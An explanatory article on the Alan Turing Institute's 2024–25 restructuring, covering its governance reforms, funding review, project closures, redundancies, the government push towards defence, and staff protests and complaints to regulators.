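# The Alan Turing Institute staff protest, project closures and redundancies, 2024–25

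## What is the Alan Turing Institute, and why was it told to change?

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national research institute for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. It is a registered charity based in the British Library in London, and it gets most of its income from government. During 2024 and 2025, its leaders closed or moved most of its research projects and put many jobs at risk. Staff protested to those leaders, the institute's board, its main public funder and the charity regulator.

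The restructuring followed from a strategy the institute published in March 2023 and from conditions its funder attached to new money a year later. In July 2025 a cabinet minister also demanded that the institute turn towards defence, but by then its leaders had already decided what would happen to most projects.

### Members, trustees and executives

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded the Alan Turing Institute in March 2015 as a joint venture with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). EPSRC is a public research funder and part of a larger one, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The institute covered only data science until it added AI in 2017, according to its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024).

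The Alan Turing Institute is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* describes who decides what. The members are EPSRC and the five universities, which signed the agreement under which the institute operates and keep some decisions for themselves. The trustees, who form the board, are legally responsible for the charity. They set its aims and strategy, approve the budget, monitor risk and recruit the chief executive. The chief executive and senior managers make up the executive leadership team, which runs the institute day to day and must carry out the board's strategy.

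A member of staff who thinks the executives are doing this badly can therefore complain to the board. Outside the institute, EPSRC and UKRI can attach conditions to their funding, and the Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales. The Commission usually examines a concern through a regulatory compliance case, and a statutory inquiry is more serious. Staff have a narrower right to be consulted about job cuts. An employer planning collective redundancies must first hold talks with the people affected, known as a redundancy consultation. Someone "at risk of redundancy" has been formally told that their job may go, but still has it.

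The universities used to have more control over the board. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) describes how, under the 2015 agreement, trustees took part in operational decisions and each had a veto. On 8 February 2024 the institute and its members changed the rules. Each founding member still has the right to one trustee, but it now offers a shortlist of people with the skills the board needs, and the board makes the appointment. The board must have at least as many independent trustees, who come from outside the founding bodies, as members' nominees. An independent trustee chairs the board and has the casting vote in a deadlock, so the independents can outvote all the university nominees if they vote together.

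The institute had less outside scientific advice after the change. A research and innovation committee that had advised the chief executive stood down. The Scientific Advisory Board, a group of international experts, had already stopped work in 2021–22, and the trustees had planned to revive it once the new strategy was published. Neither group appears in the annual report for 2024–25, the year the institute chose which projects to drop. The trustees list only a board of strategic partners in that report. In 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended bringing back external scientific advice.

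### Turing 2.0

The institute's own leaders proposed the narrower programme. In their March 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*, they promised to build on existing research to tackle problems in three areas they called "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and security. They also planned to train people in data science and AI and to inform public debate about both.

The trustees wrote more bluntly in the 2023–24 annual report that the institute's work since 2015 had been diffuse, with some of it isolated in separate programmes, and that short-term funding had constrained it. They now wanted fewer projects, each running from basic research to practical use, and they wanted to be able to explain why the Turing in particular should do each one.

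In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, proposed winding down the institute's functions and funding a new national AI laboratory called Sentinel. They argued, according to Times Higher Education, that the institute had failed to keep Britain at the front of international AI development.

### The five-year review

UKRI reviews all the institutes it funds, and EPSRC organised the review of the Turing. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired a panel with six other outside members. They worked from May to December 2023, and the report came out in April 2024. The panel was independent of the institute's management but not entirely of its customers, because two members came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, which pays for one of the institute's research centres.

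The panel saw strong evidence of high-quality research, citing among its examples Project Bluebird, an attempt to build an AI air traffic controller with NATS, the national air traffic service. It admired the institute's in-house research engineers and the Turing Way, an open handbook on doing data science reproducibly and ethically. It also liked how the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought policy makers and researchers together, which an ordinary research grant could not easily have paid for. The panel supported Turing 2.0 and recommended another five years of public funding.

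The panel doubted whether all this amounted to a *national* institute. Some academics saw the Turing as a competitor for grants, doing work any good university could have done. Other people told the panel the opposite.

The panel criticised governance most harshly. It called the 2015 arrangements "a hindrance". Every board member had a veto, so decisions were slow and change was difficult, and the founding universities risked drowning out everyone else. The panel found this hard to justify when those universities no longer paid any core funding (which covers rent, central staff, other running costs and some research). UKRI's auditors, who examined the institute at the same time, were less critical. They gave it "moderate assurance" and described a good system with room for improvement, although they also wanted a new constitution.

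The auditors were stricter than the panel about money. They gave only "limited assurance", mainly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the institute could not show that the staff costs it charged to UKRI projects matched the hours people had worked. The panel could not tell from the institute's documents how it had used its core funding, and received no financial projections for the next five years. The panel partly blamed EPSRC, which had recently been funding the institute one year at a time, making long-term planning very risky.

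EPSRC's panel then set four conditions for further core funding:

- a new constitution, under which the board would act for the whole country and not just the founding universities, by December 2024
- a clearer account of what Turing 2.0 would involve and what results to expect, by March 2024
- an implementation plan with milestones and performance measures, including which existing activities the institute would stop or repurpose, by March 2024
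- a five-year financial plan, also by March 2024

The institute had dealt with the first of these in February, before the report was public. The implementation plan is the closest the review comes to telling the institute to close projects. The panel had noticed that the institute's leaders did not say what would stop under Turing 2.0, and it wanted them to do so. But it named no project for closure and set no target for the number of closures. Jean Innes, who succeeded Sir Adrian Smith as chief executive in 2023, later wrote that the closures were in line with EPSRC's conditions. That seems right about the principle of doing less, but it doesn't explain how projects were chosen for closure, since the panel left those choices to the institute.

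The panel believed that Innes and Doug Gurr, the chair of the board, were fully committed to the strategy, but it was less confident that staff and outside partners understood it as clearly. It recommended ensuring that every team understood its place in Turing 2.0, drawing up a plan for staffing and careers, and finding ways to make the senior leadership more diverse.

### The money

In spring 2024 EPSRC awarded the institute £100m of core funding over five years, which some outlets have wrongly reported as £100m a year. The grant was set at £18m for 2024–25, rising by £1m a year to £22m in 2028–29. The panel had recommended at least £15m a year, the existing level, so the institute's core grant was growing when it began restructuring.

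The institute was nevertheless spending more than it took in. After a surplus of £5.2m in 2022–23, it and its trading subsidiary together ran a deficit of £8.8m in 2023–24 (the trustees first reported £7.9m and later restated it). In 2024–25 the deficit was £9.2m, on income of £49.0m. Staff costs rose from £22.6m to £31.5m over the same two years.

A deficit in a charity's accounts does not necessarily mean that the charity is running out of money. Funders often pay for research in advance, so a charity can record the income in one year and do most of the spending in later ones, when there is no new income to set against it. This is more or less what the Alan Turing Institute's trustees say happened. They drew on reserves, they write, while the institute was starting new projects and reviewing its old ones at the same time. The deficit for 2024–25 breaks down like this:

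| Part of the accounts, 2024–25 | Result |
|---|---|
| Funds set aside for particular projects | −£9.2m |
| Funds restricted to partners' projects | −£5.1m |
| General operations | +£4.8m |
| Trading subsidiary | +£0.3m |
| Total | −£9.2m |

The figures fit that explanation. Free reserves, those with no commitments against them, grew to £11.1m, above the trustees' £9.2m minimum. But the institute could not have kept spending at this rate, because about £7m remained in the funds set aside for particular purposes, less than it had spent from such funds in the year just ended. The trustees also forecast that the project review and the restructuring of operational teams would return the charity to surplus. So even if the deficit was deliberate, the restructuring was partly meant to save money.

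### Peter Kyle's letter

By spring 2025 the changes were well under way. In March Innes told the *Financial Times* that the institute was shifting to a small number of problems, and in April its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that it would take forward 22 of its 104 projects. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports both statements and says that 93 staff had signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024. When peers raised the matter in the House of Lords on 19 May, the science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that the review had found the institute spread thinly and that repositioning it involved "a lot of current upheaval". He added that the institute was independent and was handling the process internally. Hansard's *Science and Innovation* (2025) records the exchange.

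Seven weeks later his cabinet colleague Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, took a more interventionist approach. He wrote to Gurr that the institute should reform itself further and prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (roughly, AI that Britain can build and control for itself). He wanted an executive team with a relevant background to lead the change. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) gives the fullest account of what he offered in return. The institute should keep the funding it needed to carry out reforms and deliver Turing 2.0, and the government would hold its defence and security research funding at the current level for three years. But ministers might review the longer-term funding arrangement as early as 2026.

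Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, and a charity's trustees set its strategy, so his leverage was money. Further government investment would depend on the institute delivering what he had described, and he also wanted "reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026–27, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The threat of a review was perhaps weaker than it sounded, because the £100m grant already included one at its midpoint. Answering a parliamentary question in September, Vallance described the letter as "proposing" changes, according to UK Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

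Kyle's letter is hard to reconcile with the strategy he promised to fund. Turing 2.0 gave health and the environment the same standing as defence, and the review panel had endorsed all three. But Kyle wrote that the institute's non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

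The institute already worked in defence. That same month, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, accused it of spreading itself too thin while ignoring defence and national security, and called for an entirely new board, as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported. The review panel also heard that the institute was spread too thin, but the claim that it ignored defence is hard to square with its accounts. In 2024–25, the subsidiary that holds the institute's defence and security partnership brought in £14.4m, nearly 30 per cent of total income.

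The institute welcomed the letter and promised to do more on defence. It had already decided to end 78 research projects before Kyle wrote. Innes lists those decisions in her report on the year to March 2025, which ended three months before his letter, so Computer Weekly was wrong to later credit him with the whole transformation, including those closures. The institute had also already cut its programme to three challenges, and his letter pushed it towards just one of them. In 2026 UKRI's review panel recommended much the same.

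## What was closed, and how many jobs were at risk?

The Alan Turing Institute restructured in two stages, each with a redundancy consultation. In 2024–25 it reviewed its research projects and decided to end about three quarters of them, and in 2025 it restructured its operational teams. Around 140 people were reportedly at risk in the first stage and around 50 in the second, but the accounts record only 13 termination payments in the year to March 2025.

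### Two redundancy consultations

The institute opened the first consultation in October 2024, and it reportedly affected about 140 of some 440 staff. The figure of 140 is not very solid. *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review significant changes ordered*, a 2026 summary on the jobs site AcademicJobs, gives it as "up to 140".

Five months later, at the end of March 2025, the institute was still considering job losses, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. Fudzilla's *Turing Institute axes quarter of projects* (2025), which relays Innes's interview with the *Financial Times*, also described the layoffs as not yet final.

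After the project review, Innes and her colleagues began reviewing the operational teams. Civil Society, citing the *Guardian*, reported that by August 2025 the institute had told around 50 of its more than 400 employees that their jobs were at risk. BusinessCloud reported redundancies affecting about 10 per cent of the workforce, probably the same people.

It isn't clear that all 50 worked in operations. If they did, about half of the operations staff were at risk, since those teams averaged 98 people in 2024–25. That September, Vallance told Parliament the consultation was meant to concentrate the institute's activities on fewer projects, which suggests it covered researchers too.

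The second round also took months. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported in early September that the institute was looking to complete its transformation programme. When the trustees signed their annual report on 9 December, they still described the restructuring of operational teams as "currently ongoing".

### What "at risk" means

UK employers must consult collectively if they propose to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days. The government's guidance, *Making staff redundant*, sets out the steps. The employer notifies the Redundancy Payments Service, a government office. It then tells union or elected staff representatives in writing why it proposes the redundancies, how many and what types of jobs are involved, how it will select people and how it will calculate redundancy pay. The two sides must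 discuss ways to avoid or reduce the redundancies. The employer must aim for agreement but doesn't have to reach it, and it can issue redundancy notices only when the consultation is complete.

The talks must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. The Department for Business and Trade's *Strengthening collective redundancy rights* (21 October 2024) gives the same thresholds, so these rules applied when the institute opened its first consultation.

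An employer must not decide on any redundancies before consulting, according to *When to begin consultation*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. So the institute could not lawfully have settled on 140 dismissals in October 2024. The number of people at risk is usually larger than the number of planned job cuts, because the employer may have to choose between several people who do similar work. Acas' *When you must consult* gives the example of an accountancy firm that needs 25 redundancies and puts 30 people at risk. Some of those at risk may then volunteer to leave, and others may move to different jobs with the same employer.

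The number at risk can also understate how many people leave, because an employer doesn't have to count people whose fixed-term contracts are ending, such as a researcher whose contract runs out as a project closes. This could matter at the institute, whose trustees had complained about short-term funding.

### A quarter of the projects, or three quarters?

In spring 2025 the press reported that the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 projects. Innes later wrote in the Alan Turing Institute's annual report that it had reviewed over 100 projects and decided to "close, spin out or complete" 78 of them. Both can be true. The breakdown that Fudzilla took from the *Financial Times* looks like this:

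| Outcome, as reported in spring 2025 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Closing | 21 |
| Moving elsewhere | 4 |
| Completing | 49 |
| Undecided | 5 |
| Continuing, some with changes | 22 |
| Total | 101 |

The 21 closures and four transfers make 25, almost a quarter of the projects. Adding the 49 completions gives 74, four fewer than Innes's figure of 78. Four of the five undecided projects may have ended later, which would explain the difference, but nobody has confirmed this.

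By Girolami's count, 22 of 104 projects would continue and 82 would not. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords in May that the institute was shutting "at least 21" projects, according to Hansard. He seems to have been counting only the outright closures.

Most of the disagreement is about the 49 projects counted as completed. A project can be complete because its grant ran out on schedule, which happens at every research institute each year. The trustees mention elsewhere in the annual report that a number of grant-funded projects concluded during 2024–25. If most of the 49 were like that, the restructuring ended far fewer than 78 projects. But Innes describes completing projects as a decision, and says that none of the 78 fit the new strategy. A project that ends on schedule doesn't require a decision, so she was probably including some that the institute ended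 early or could have extended.

The restructuring ended at least 25 projects, counting the four that moved, and perhaps as many as 78. It's hard to be more precise because the annual report doesn't list the projects or give their end dates.

### What ended and what survived

Many of the projects the institute closed or transferred were about online safety, health inequality and AI ethics, according to BusinessCloud. Health inequality projects were among them even though health was one of the three areas the institute had chosen to keep, so fitting one of those areas evidently did not guarantee that a project would stay at the institute. Innes wrote that the decisions were "no reflection on the quality of the work" and came from the need to achieve impact at scale.

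In March 2025 the institute still had £0.6m set aside for work on safe and ethical AI, left over from two £1m donations that DeepMind and the Aphorism Foundation made in 2019. BusinessCloud also mentions the loss of a University of Warwick scheme that trained students on data projects for public bodies and charities, but it ended in 2023, before the project review.

The surviving work is mostly in large projects that the institute calls missions:

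- **Defence and national security.** A new mission aims to protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure from cyberattack. One of its tools imitates an industrial control system so that malware will reveal what it is trying to do. The institute also kept three research centres in this area, and its work with NATS on AI air traffic control.
- **Environment and sustainability.** One mission works on forecasting the weather and sea ice, partly with the Met Office. Another looks for ways to cut emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure.
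- **Health.** Researchers build "cardiac digital twins", computer models of individual patients' hearts, and have made more than 3,800 of them with King's College London and Imperial College London. A partnership with the drug company Roche also continues.
- **Fundamental research.** This mission develops AI that can stand in for slow simulations of physical systems.

According to Hansard, Vallance told the Lords in May 2025 that the institute also had the AI Standards Hub. The institute announced its new programme in October 2025, again with cardiac twins as the health mission, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

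Health may have become a lower priority since then. A job advert from October 2026 on the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* page lists the institute's mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI, with no mention of health. It is odd to leave out one of the three main areas, but standard wording in an advert doesn't amount to a decision to drop it.

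### The public policy programme

It is hard to say whether the public policy programme closed. It helped the public sector use AI, and the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* called it successful. The programme also worked with the public, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Impact* page for it features a manifesto, published just before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in which children asked for better education about AI.

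During 2024–25 the trustees received an independent external review of what they call the Digital Society and Policy programme. That seems to be either the same programme under a new name or a wider one that included it. They mention the review only as an example of outside advice they took, and don't give its findings.

In May 2025 a former trustee asked Vallance in the Lords whether the institute could play a pivotal role in preparing public servants and regulators for AI. Vallance replied that it was working closely with government on issues that would lead to more use of AI in the public sector. Two months later Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, the programme's long-standing co-directors, left the institute. The BBC gives no reason for their departure.

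In September, a parliamentarian asked the government for its view of the programme's "potential closure", which the two departures seemed to suggest, and of how closure would affect the institute's charitable mission. Vallance addressed neither point and repeated his position from May that the institute was independent and would handle such matters internally, according to UK Parliament. The concern about the charitable mission was probably weak, because the institute's legal purpose, to further education in data science for the public benefit, is broad enough to survive the loss of one programme.

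By December, the annual report described a "developing" Digital Society and Policy function that would respond to demand and bring in outside expertise. This is much less than a programme with two directors and its own research, though the institute could fairly say it had not abandoned policy work. A count of closed projects can miss this kind of change, because a programme can lose its leaders and much of its purpose without anyone recording a closure.

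### The case for fewer projects

Innes argued that an institute founded for data science had to modernise because AI had advanced so much. In the annual report, she said the crucial lesson of the institute's first ten years was the need to focus.

A spokesperson was more specific in August 2025, telling The Stack that the institute should do research that companies and individual universities can't or won't do. This is a sensible answer to the academics who saw the Turing as just another competitor for grants. It's less obvious why the public policy programme shrank under this test, since helping government departments use AI seems like a natural job for a national institute.

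Innes also denied that the changes were about cutting the budget. The accounts partly support her. The trustees moved £5m from general funds into the new challenge programmes during 2024–25, and the institute spent nearly £2m of it that year. The trustees expected the restructuring to save money, but warned that a fall in grant income would offset the savings at first. Research projects often bring in their own grants, so closing them reduces a deficit slowly.

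Cutting projects did not by itself satisfy UKRI, the institute's funder. In 2026 UKRI's reviewers still wanted a single clear mission and more transparent priorities. By November, however, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported "positive progress" on value for money.

### How many people lost their jobs?

The institute employed an average of 433 people in 2024–25, only five fewer than the year before. Cuts made near the end of the year have little effect on a twelve-month average, so we can't learn much from this about the first round. The mix of staff changed more. The number in science and innovation rose from 117 to 144, while the number supporting them fell from 205 to 175. The trustees don't explain this change, and some of it may be people changing category.

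According to the notes on staff costs, the institute made termination payments to 13 people, totalling £160,437, compared with nine people and £34,294 the year before. The average payment rose from about £3,800 to £12,300, as one would expect if more of the payments were for redundancy. But the notes don't separate redundancy from other termination payments.

The accounts also include £166,049 set aside for staff who had received notice of compulsory redundancy by 31 March 2025. About £131,000 was for termination payments, and the rest was for social security and legal advice. The trustees don't say how many people this covers, but if the payments were similar to the earlier ones, it would be about 11. With the 13 people already paid, that would bring the total to roughly two dozen, far fewer than 140.

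This rough estimate leaves out anyone who resigned or whose contract expired. Clement-Jones told the Lords that three of the four science and innovation directors had resigned, along with the chief technology officer, Jonathan Starck, who left in May 2025 after about eight months. Whatever the reasons for them, such resignations reduce the workforce without adding to redundancy costs.

The institute spent £0.8m in 2024–25 from the fund for its reorganisation, including the restructuring. Its legal fees rose from £183,000 to £658,000 and its consultancy costs from £63,000 to £262,000, but the accounts don't show how much of either went on job cuts.

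None of these figures covers people who received notice after March 2025, so they miss all of the second round and possibly much of the first. The 2025–26 accounts should supply some of the missing figures, but as of May 2026 the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the institute stopped at March 2025.

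## What did staff protest about, and how did the leadership answer?

Three staff protests at the Alan Turing Institute became public between early 2024 and August 2025, with staff taking each complaint to a higher authority than the last.

| Date | Who protested | Addressee | Main complaint | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 180 people | Three senior executives | Too few women in senior science posts | Answers about recruitment |
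| December 2024 | 93 staff | Board of trustees | No confidence in the executives | Intervention by the board |
| August 2025 | Anonymous staff, number unknown | Charity Commission | Spending, governance and culture | New leaders |

### Four new directors, all men

In January 2024 the institute appointed four men as directors of science and innovation, one for each of its three grand challenges and one for fundamental research. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute hits ‘key milestone’ in AI strategy* reported that the institute called this a key step towards carrying out Turing 2.0. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints directors to tackle societal issues* (2024) reported that the environment post went to Marc Deisenroth, a professor of machine learning at University College London.

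The next month more than 180 people signed a letter to Innes, chief operating officer Jonathan Atkins and chief scientist Mark Girolami. If the signatories were employees, as Personnel Today reported, they made up about 40 per cent of the staff. But the institute attributes the letter to "the Turing community", a phrase it often uses to include students.

The signatories wrote that they looked forward to working with the new directors, and took care not to attack them. They asked how the institute encouraged applications from under-represented groups and how many women had been shortlisted. They also asked the leaders to consider whether "all voices are being heard" in recruitment and decisions.

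This was not a letter of no confidence, although it is sometimes remembered as one. Faragher (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations*, wrote that around 180 staff had declared no confidence in the leadership, which seems to confuse this letter with December's. The error roughly doubles the number of staff known to have lost confidence in their leaders.

Innes replied that the institute made appointments "through free and fair competition and on the basis of merit". She also said that diverse leadership was critically important and that she welcomed dialogue about what more the institute could do. Her point about merit doesn't really answer the signatories' questions about who applied and who was shortlisted, since a fair competition will still appoint a man if all the candidates are men.

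### What the institute's own figures show

The institute had already admitted to the problem in its *Gender Pay Gap Report* (2023), which gave a median pay gap of 13.2 per cent, a little below the 14.9 per cent for scientific research and development nationally. The institute attributed the gap mainly to the number of men in higher pay bands. In April 2022, women made up half of all employees but only 38 per cent of researchers and 24 per cent of those in senior research posts.

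The same report set targets for March 2025 to raise women's share of both research and senior research posts by at least 5 per cent (presumably percentage points). The institute made Girolami responsible for these two targets and Atkins for getting more women into leadership. So two of the three executives who received the letter were already responsible for addressing the problems staff raised in it.

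They don't seem to have made much progress by then. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report* for the year to September 2024, women were 37 per cent of researchers, against 49 per cent across UK higher education. That comparison is a bit unfair to the institute, because the national figure covers every academic subject and women are scarcer in data science and AI. Women's share of senior research posts would be more relevant, but the institute withheld it because the group was so small that people might have been identified.

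Personnel Today counted six women and 13 men among the leaders the signatories were concerned about. If the 13 men included the four new directors, and their posts were new, the appointments reduced women's share from 40 per cent to 32 per cent.

Four men in a row is still weak evidence of bias by the people who chose them. Four random picks from a large pool that was 24 per cent women, the same share as among the institute's own senior researchers, would all be men about a third of the time. This supports Innes's case that the competition was fair. It also makes the signatories' questions about applications and shortlists more important, because fair selection from a pool with few women will usually still produce few women.

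The institute did more about this than Innes's public reply might suggest. Its equality team ran a Diverse Leaders project, which tried a new way of attracting candidates for director posts, reviewed recruitment data and held focus groups with staff. The team wrote that the letter had highlighted the importance of this work, though it's unclear whether the project started before or after it. The team acknowledged gaps in the institute's data.

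The figures for women were better below senior level. Women were 55 per cent of the researchers recruited to a three-year fellowship scheme in 2023–24, and received 51 per cent of promotions across the institute. But the institute's equality strategy expired in 2024, and the institute planned to rely on a 12-month interim plan during the restructuring.

### The letter of no confidence

The second letter came in December 2024, two months after the institute opened its first redundancy consultation. It was addressed to the board, the only body that could replace Innes. The 93 signatories, about a fifth of the staff, said they had no confidence in the executive leadership team and asked the board to intervene.

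BusinessCloud reports that staff complained about governance, transparency, diversity and strategic direction as well as the redundancies. The signatories reportedly blamed poor decisions and a lack of accountability for a collapse of trust in the leadership, and described rising stress and burnout. They also warned that cost cuts were putting the institute's reputation at risk, according to Civil Society.

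An internal review reportedly reached similar conclusions, but the institute does not seem to have published it. The review would be important evidence if the reviewers traced the problems to the executives' decisions, but much weaker if they only recorded that staff were stressed and distrustful, as people often are when their employer is cutting jobs.

The complaint about strategy and communication has some outside support, as EPSRC's review panel had already doubted how well staff understood Turing 2.0. According to BusinessCloud, staff later called the project closures abrupt, poorly communicated and at odds with the institute's founding principles.

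About half as many people signed this letter as the first. Fewer may have agreed with it, but it was also riskier to sign, because signatories were accusing their own managers of failing while those managers were deciding whose jobs to cut. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many staff had lost confidence.

Neither the board nor the executives seem to have answered the letter in public. The closest to a reply was Innes's interview with the *Financial Times* in March 2025, in which she defended "a big strategic shift to a much more focused agenda", as the BBC quoted her. Her defence addressed the complaint about direction, but not those about trust, accountability or the way executives treated staff. The board kept her in post, and she announced her resignation in September 2025, nine months after the letter.

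### The complaint to the Charity Commission

In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the charity regulator. They stayed anonymous because of what they called "a well-founded fear of retaliation", and emailed a copy of the complaint to the BBC as "concerned staff members". It isn't known how many people made the complaint.

They raised eight issues. Press reports don't set these out one by one, and some of the following may overlap, but the complainants alleged at least that:

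- leaders had made spending decisions without transparency, measurable outcomes or evidence that trustees had overseen them
- poor delivery, unstable governance and a lack of transparency had alarmed public and private funders
- the £100m government grant was at risk, and losing it could cause the institute to collapse
- trustees had failed to provide direction or ensure accountability, a charge reported by The Stack
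- the institute was failing to deliver its charitable mission
- the board had presided over a culture of "fear and defensiveness"
- staff had raised their concerns with the leaders, including Gurr, who had taken "no meaningful action"

The BBC summarised the first allegation as misuse of public funds, but in the passages it quoted, staff accused leaders only of spending money without showing what it achieved or who had checked it. They did not allege there that anyone took money for themselves.

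UKRI's auditors and the review panel had found gaps in the institute's financial records. Those gaps make this accusation more believable, but they don't show that the spending was improper. They also predate most of the restructuring, so they can't show whether trustees oversaw it properly.

The warning of collapse depended on the government withdrawing its grant. Kyle had put conditions on future funding but had not withdrawn the grant. Losing the whole grant would have been a real danger, because it was due to provide £19m in 2025–26 and the institute's £11.1m of free reserves would have replaced that income for about seven months.

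The allegation about culture is the hardest to check from outside. The complainants stayed anonymous, which fits the allegation, but people may do that at a well-run employer too, especially during redundancies. Faragher quotes an adviser who thought "the crisis in terms of people is real" and said many staff stayed because they believed in the institute's public work. The adviser had seen no plan to keep these staff happy, which would have meant keeping some projects outside defence and security.

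### Why the complainants called the reply "performative"

The institute first replied through a spokesperson, who said its new phase required "substantial organisational change". The institute also said that the Commission had not notified it of any complaint, and that an earlier complaint to UKRI had led to an independent investigation that found no concerns.

Innes and Gurr then wrote to staff. According to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, they acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging" and said more people would lose their jobs or not have their contracts renewed. They wrote that they had not seen the complaint but were committed to honesty, integrity and transparency, and they included a link to the institute's whistleblowing guidelines.

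The leadership did not respond directly to the accusations of retaliation and defensiveness, and did not mention changing the management team. The complainants told the BBC that the response was "performative" and "just talk, no action, nothing has changed".

Innes and Gurr hadn't seen the document, so it's reasonable that they didn't answer it point by point. But the BBC had already published the main accusations, so the two could have said something about the culture. The link to the whistleblowing guidelines was unlikely to reassure people who said they feared retaliation and had already raised their concerns internally.

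Innes and Gurr gave the minister a much more specific answer. In a statement on 15 August they promised to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and called this "our duty" at a time of national need. They had already set up a working group of government officials and institute staff that would meet regularly, and they planned closer relationships with the defence and security sector at executive and board level.

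Gurr told staff that defence would not be the "sole focus", but the promise to continue other work was conditional. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), environment and health research would continue where it could support the government's missions and the interests of philanthropic and private funders. This would have offered little reassurance to staff who worked on other subjects, such as AI ethics or public policy.

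After Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, Gurr and other leaders held a staff meeting. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports, without naming its source, that they said health and environment work might continue with money from outside government. They reportedly said later that the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities. They also allegedly told staff that ministers weren't interested in digital society and policy. If the account is accurate, it helps explain why the public policy programme shrank.

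The complainants called Innes's departure only a "first step" and wanted an overhaul of "board and executive alike", according to a report carried by GMX. Another member of staff told Times Higher Education that some trustees and executives had been in post for many years before she arrived. Several of the complaint's allegations were against the board, and replacing the chief executive would not by itself improve the trustees' oversight.

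Gurr did not answer the allegations directly until October, when he told the BBC that there was "no substance" to them and that an independent third-party investigation had upheld none of them (HR Grapevine, *Turing AI Institute chair denies 'toxic internal culture' allegations*, 2025). He did not name the investigator.

### Were staff just defending their own projects?

Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress*, argued in UnHerd (2025) that the August complaint came from staff aggrieved that the institute had cut their projects and put their jobs at risk. These projects, in areas such as online safety and health inequality, were the kind of work Kyle thought the institute should not be doing. Chalmers believed that appeasing the staff would take the institute further from the government's goals and might drive away its defence and security specialists.

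Chalmers criticised much of the institute's other work, saying the institute was slow to see the importance of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and often got lost in politicised debates about ethics. The defence team was separate from the rest, employed people from outside universities and worked directly with the security services. Chalmers says people in AI respected it more than the rest of the institute.

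Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Staff sent the December letter during the first redundancy consultation, and the August complaint came soon after the institute told about 50 people that their jobs were at risk. People who thought the closures broke with the institute's founding principles disagreed with the new strategy. In September one employee, who had consulted colleagues, told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute.

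But Chalmers offers no evidence about who the complainants were, and their anonymity makes this hard to establish. Not all the discontented staff wanted to save the old programme, either. Faragher mentions one source who thought the government should force the institute to focus on defence and security, and "just shut it down and start again". The complainants themselves wanted new leaders, which was also one of Kyle's demands.

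The first letter also doesn't fit the theory easily. Staff sent it eight months before the redundancy consultation, and it was about who would lead the new strategy. They might have guessed that a strategy of fewer projects would lead to job losses, but they didn't object to the strategy in the passages the press quoted. The dispute over diversity therefore began before the cuts, and diversity was still among the complaints in December.

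Concerns about governance also predate the cuts and didn't come only from staff. In April 2024, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported the review panel's finding that the institute's governance was holding it back. This only partly supports the staff, because the panel was mostly criticising the old constitution, while staff were complaining about what the executives and trustees did after the institute had replaced it.

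In September 2025, Lord Clement-Jones, who had no project at the institute, made a criticism closer to the staff's. He told Times Higher Education that a focus on defence wasn't "inherently problematic", but objected to using it as "cover for broader institutional failure".

The complainants could have been right about the spending and the culture even if Chalmers was right about their motives. People whose projects are closing have a reason to exaggerate, but they may also have seen how the leaders made the decisions. Chalmers also criticised those leaders, accusing them of playing the government and EPSRC off against each other until interest faded. As evidence, he wrote on 14 August that Innes and Gurr had both told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus. Innes and Gurr published their promise to step up defence work the next day.

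## Did outside bodies uphold the complaints?

No outside body has publicly upheld the staff allegations against the Alan Turing Institute's leaders. An unnamed reviewer reportedly found nothing wrong, and the Charity Commission gave the trustees formal advice and closed its case. UKRI criticised the institute's strategy and value for money but did not rule on its leaders' conduct. By May 2026 both the chief executive and the chair had left.

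### The complaint to UKRI

Before the August 2025 complaint to the Charity Commission, someone complained anonymously about the institute to UKRI. The institute and UKRI later gave accounts that sound contradictory. The institute said an independent investigation had found no concerns. UKRI told Civil Society that it had passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team and had not investigated it, because the institute was a separate legal entity.

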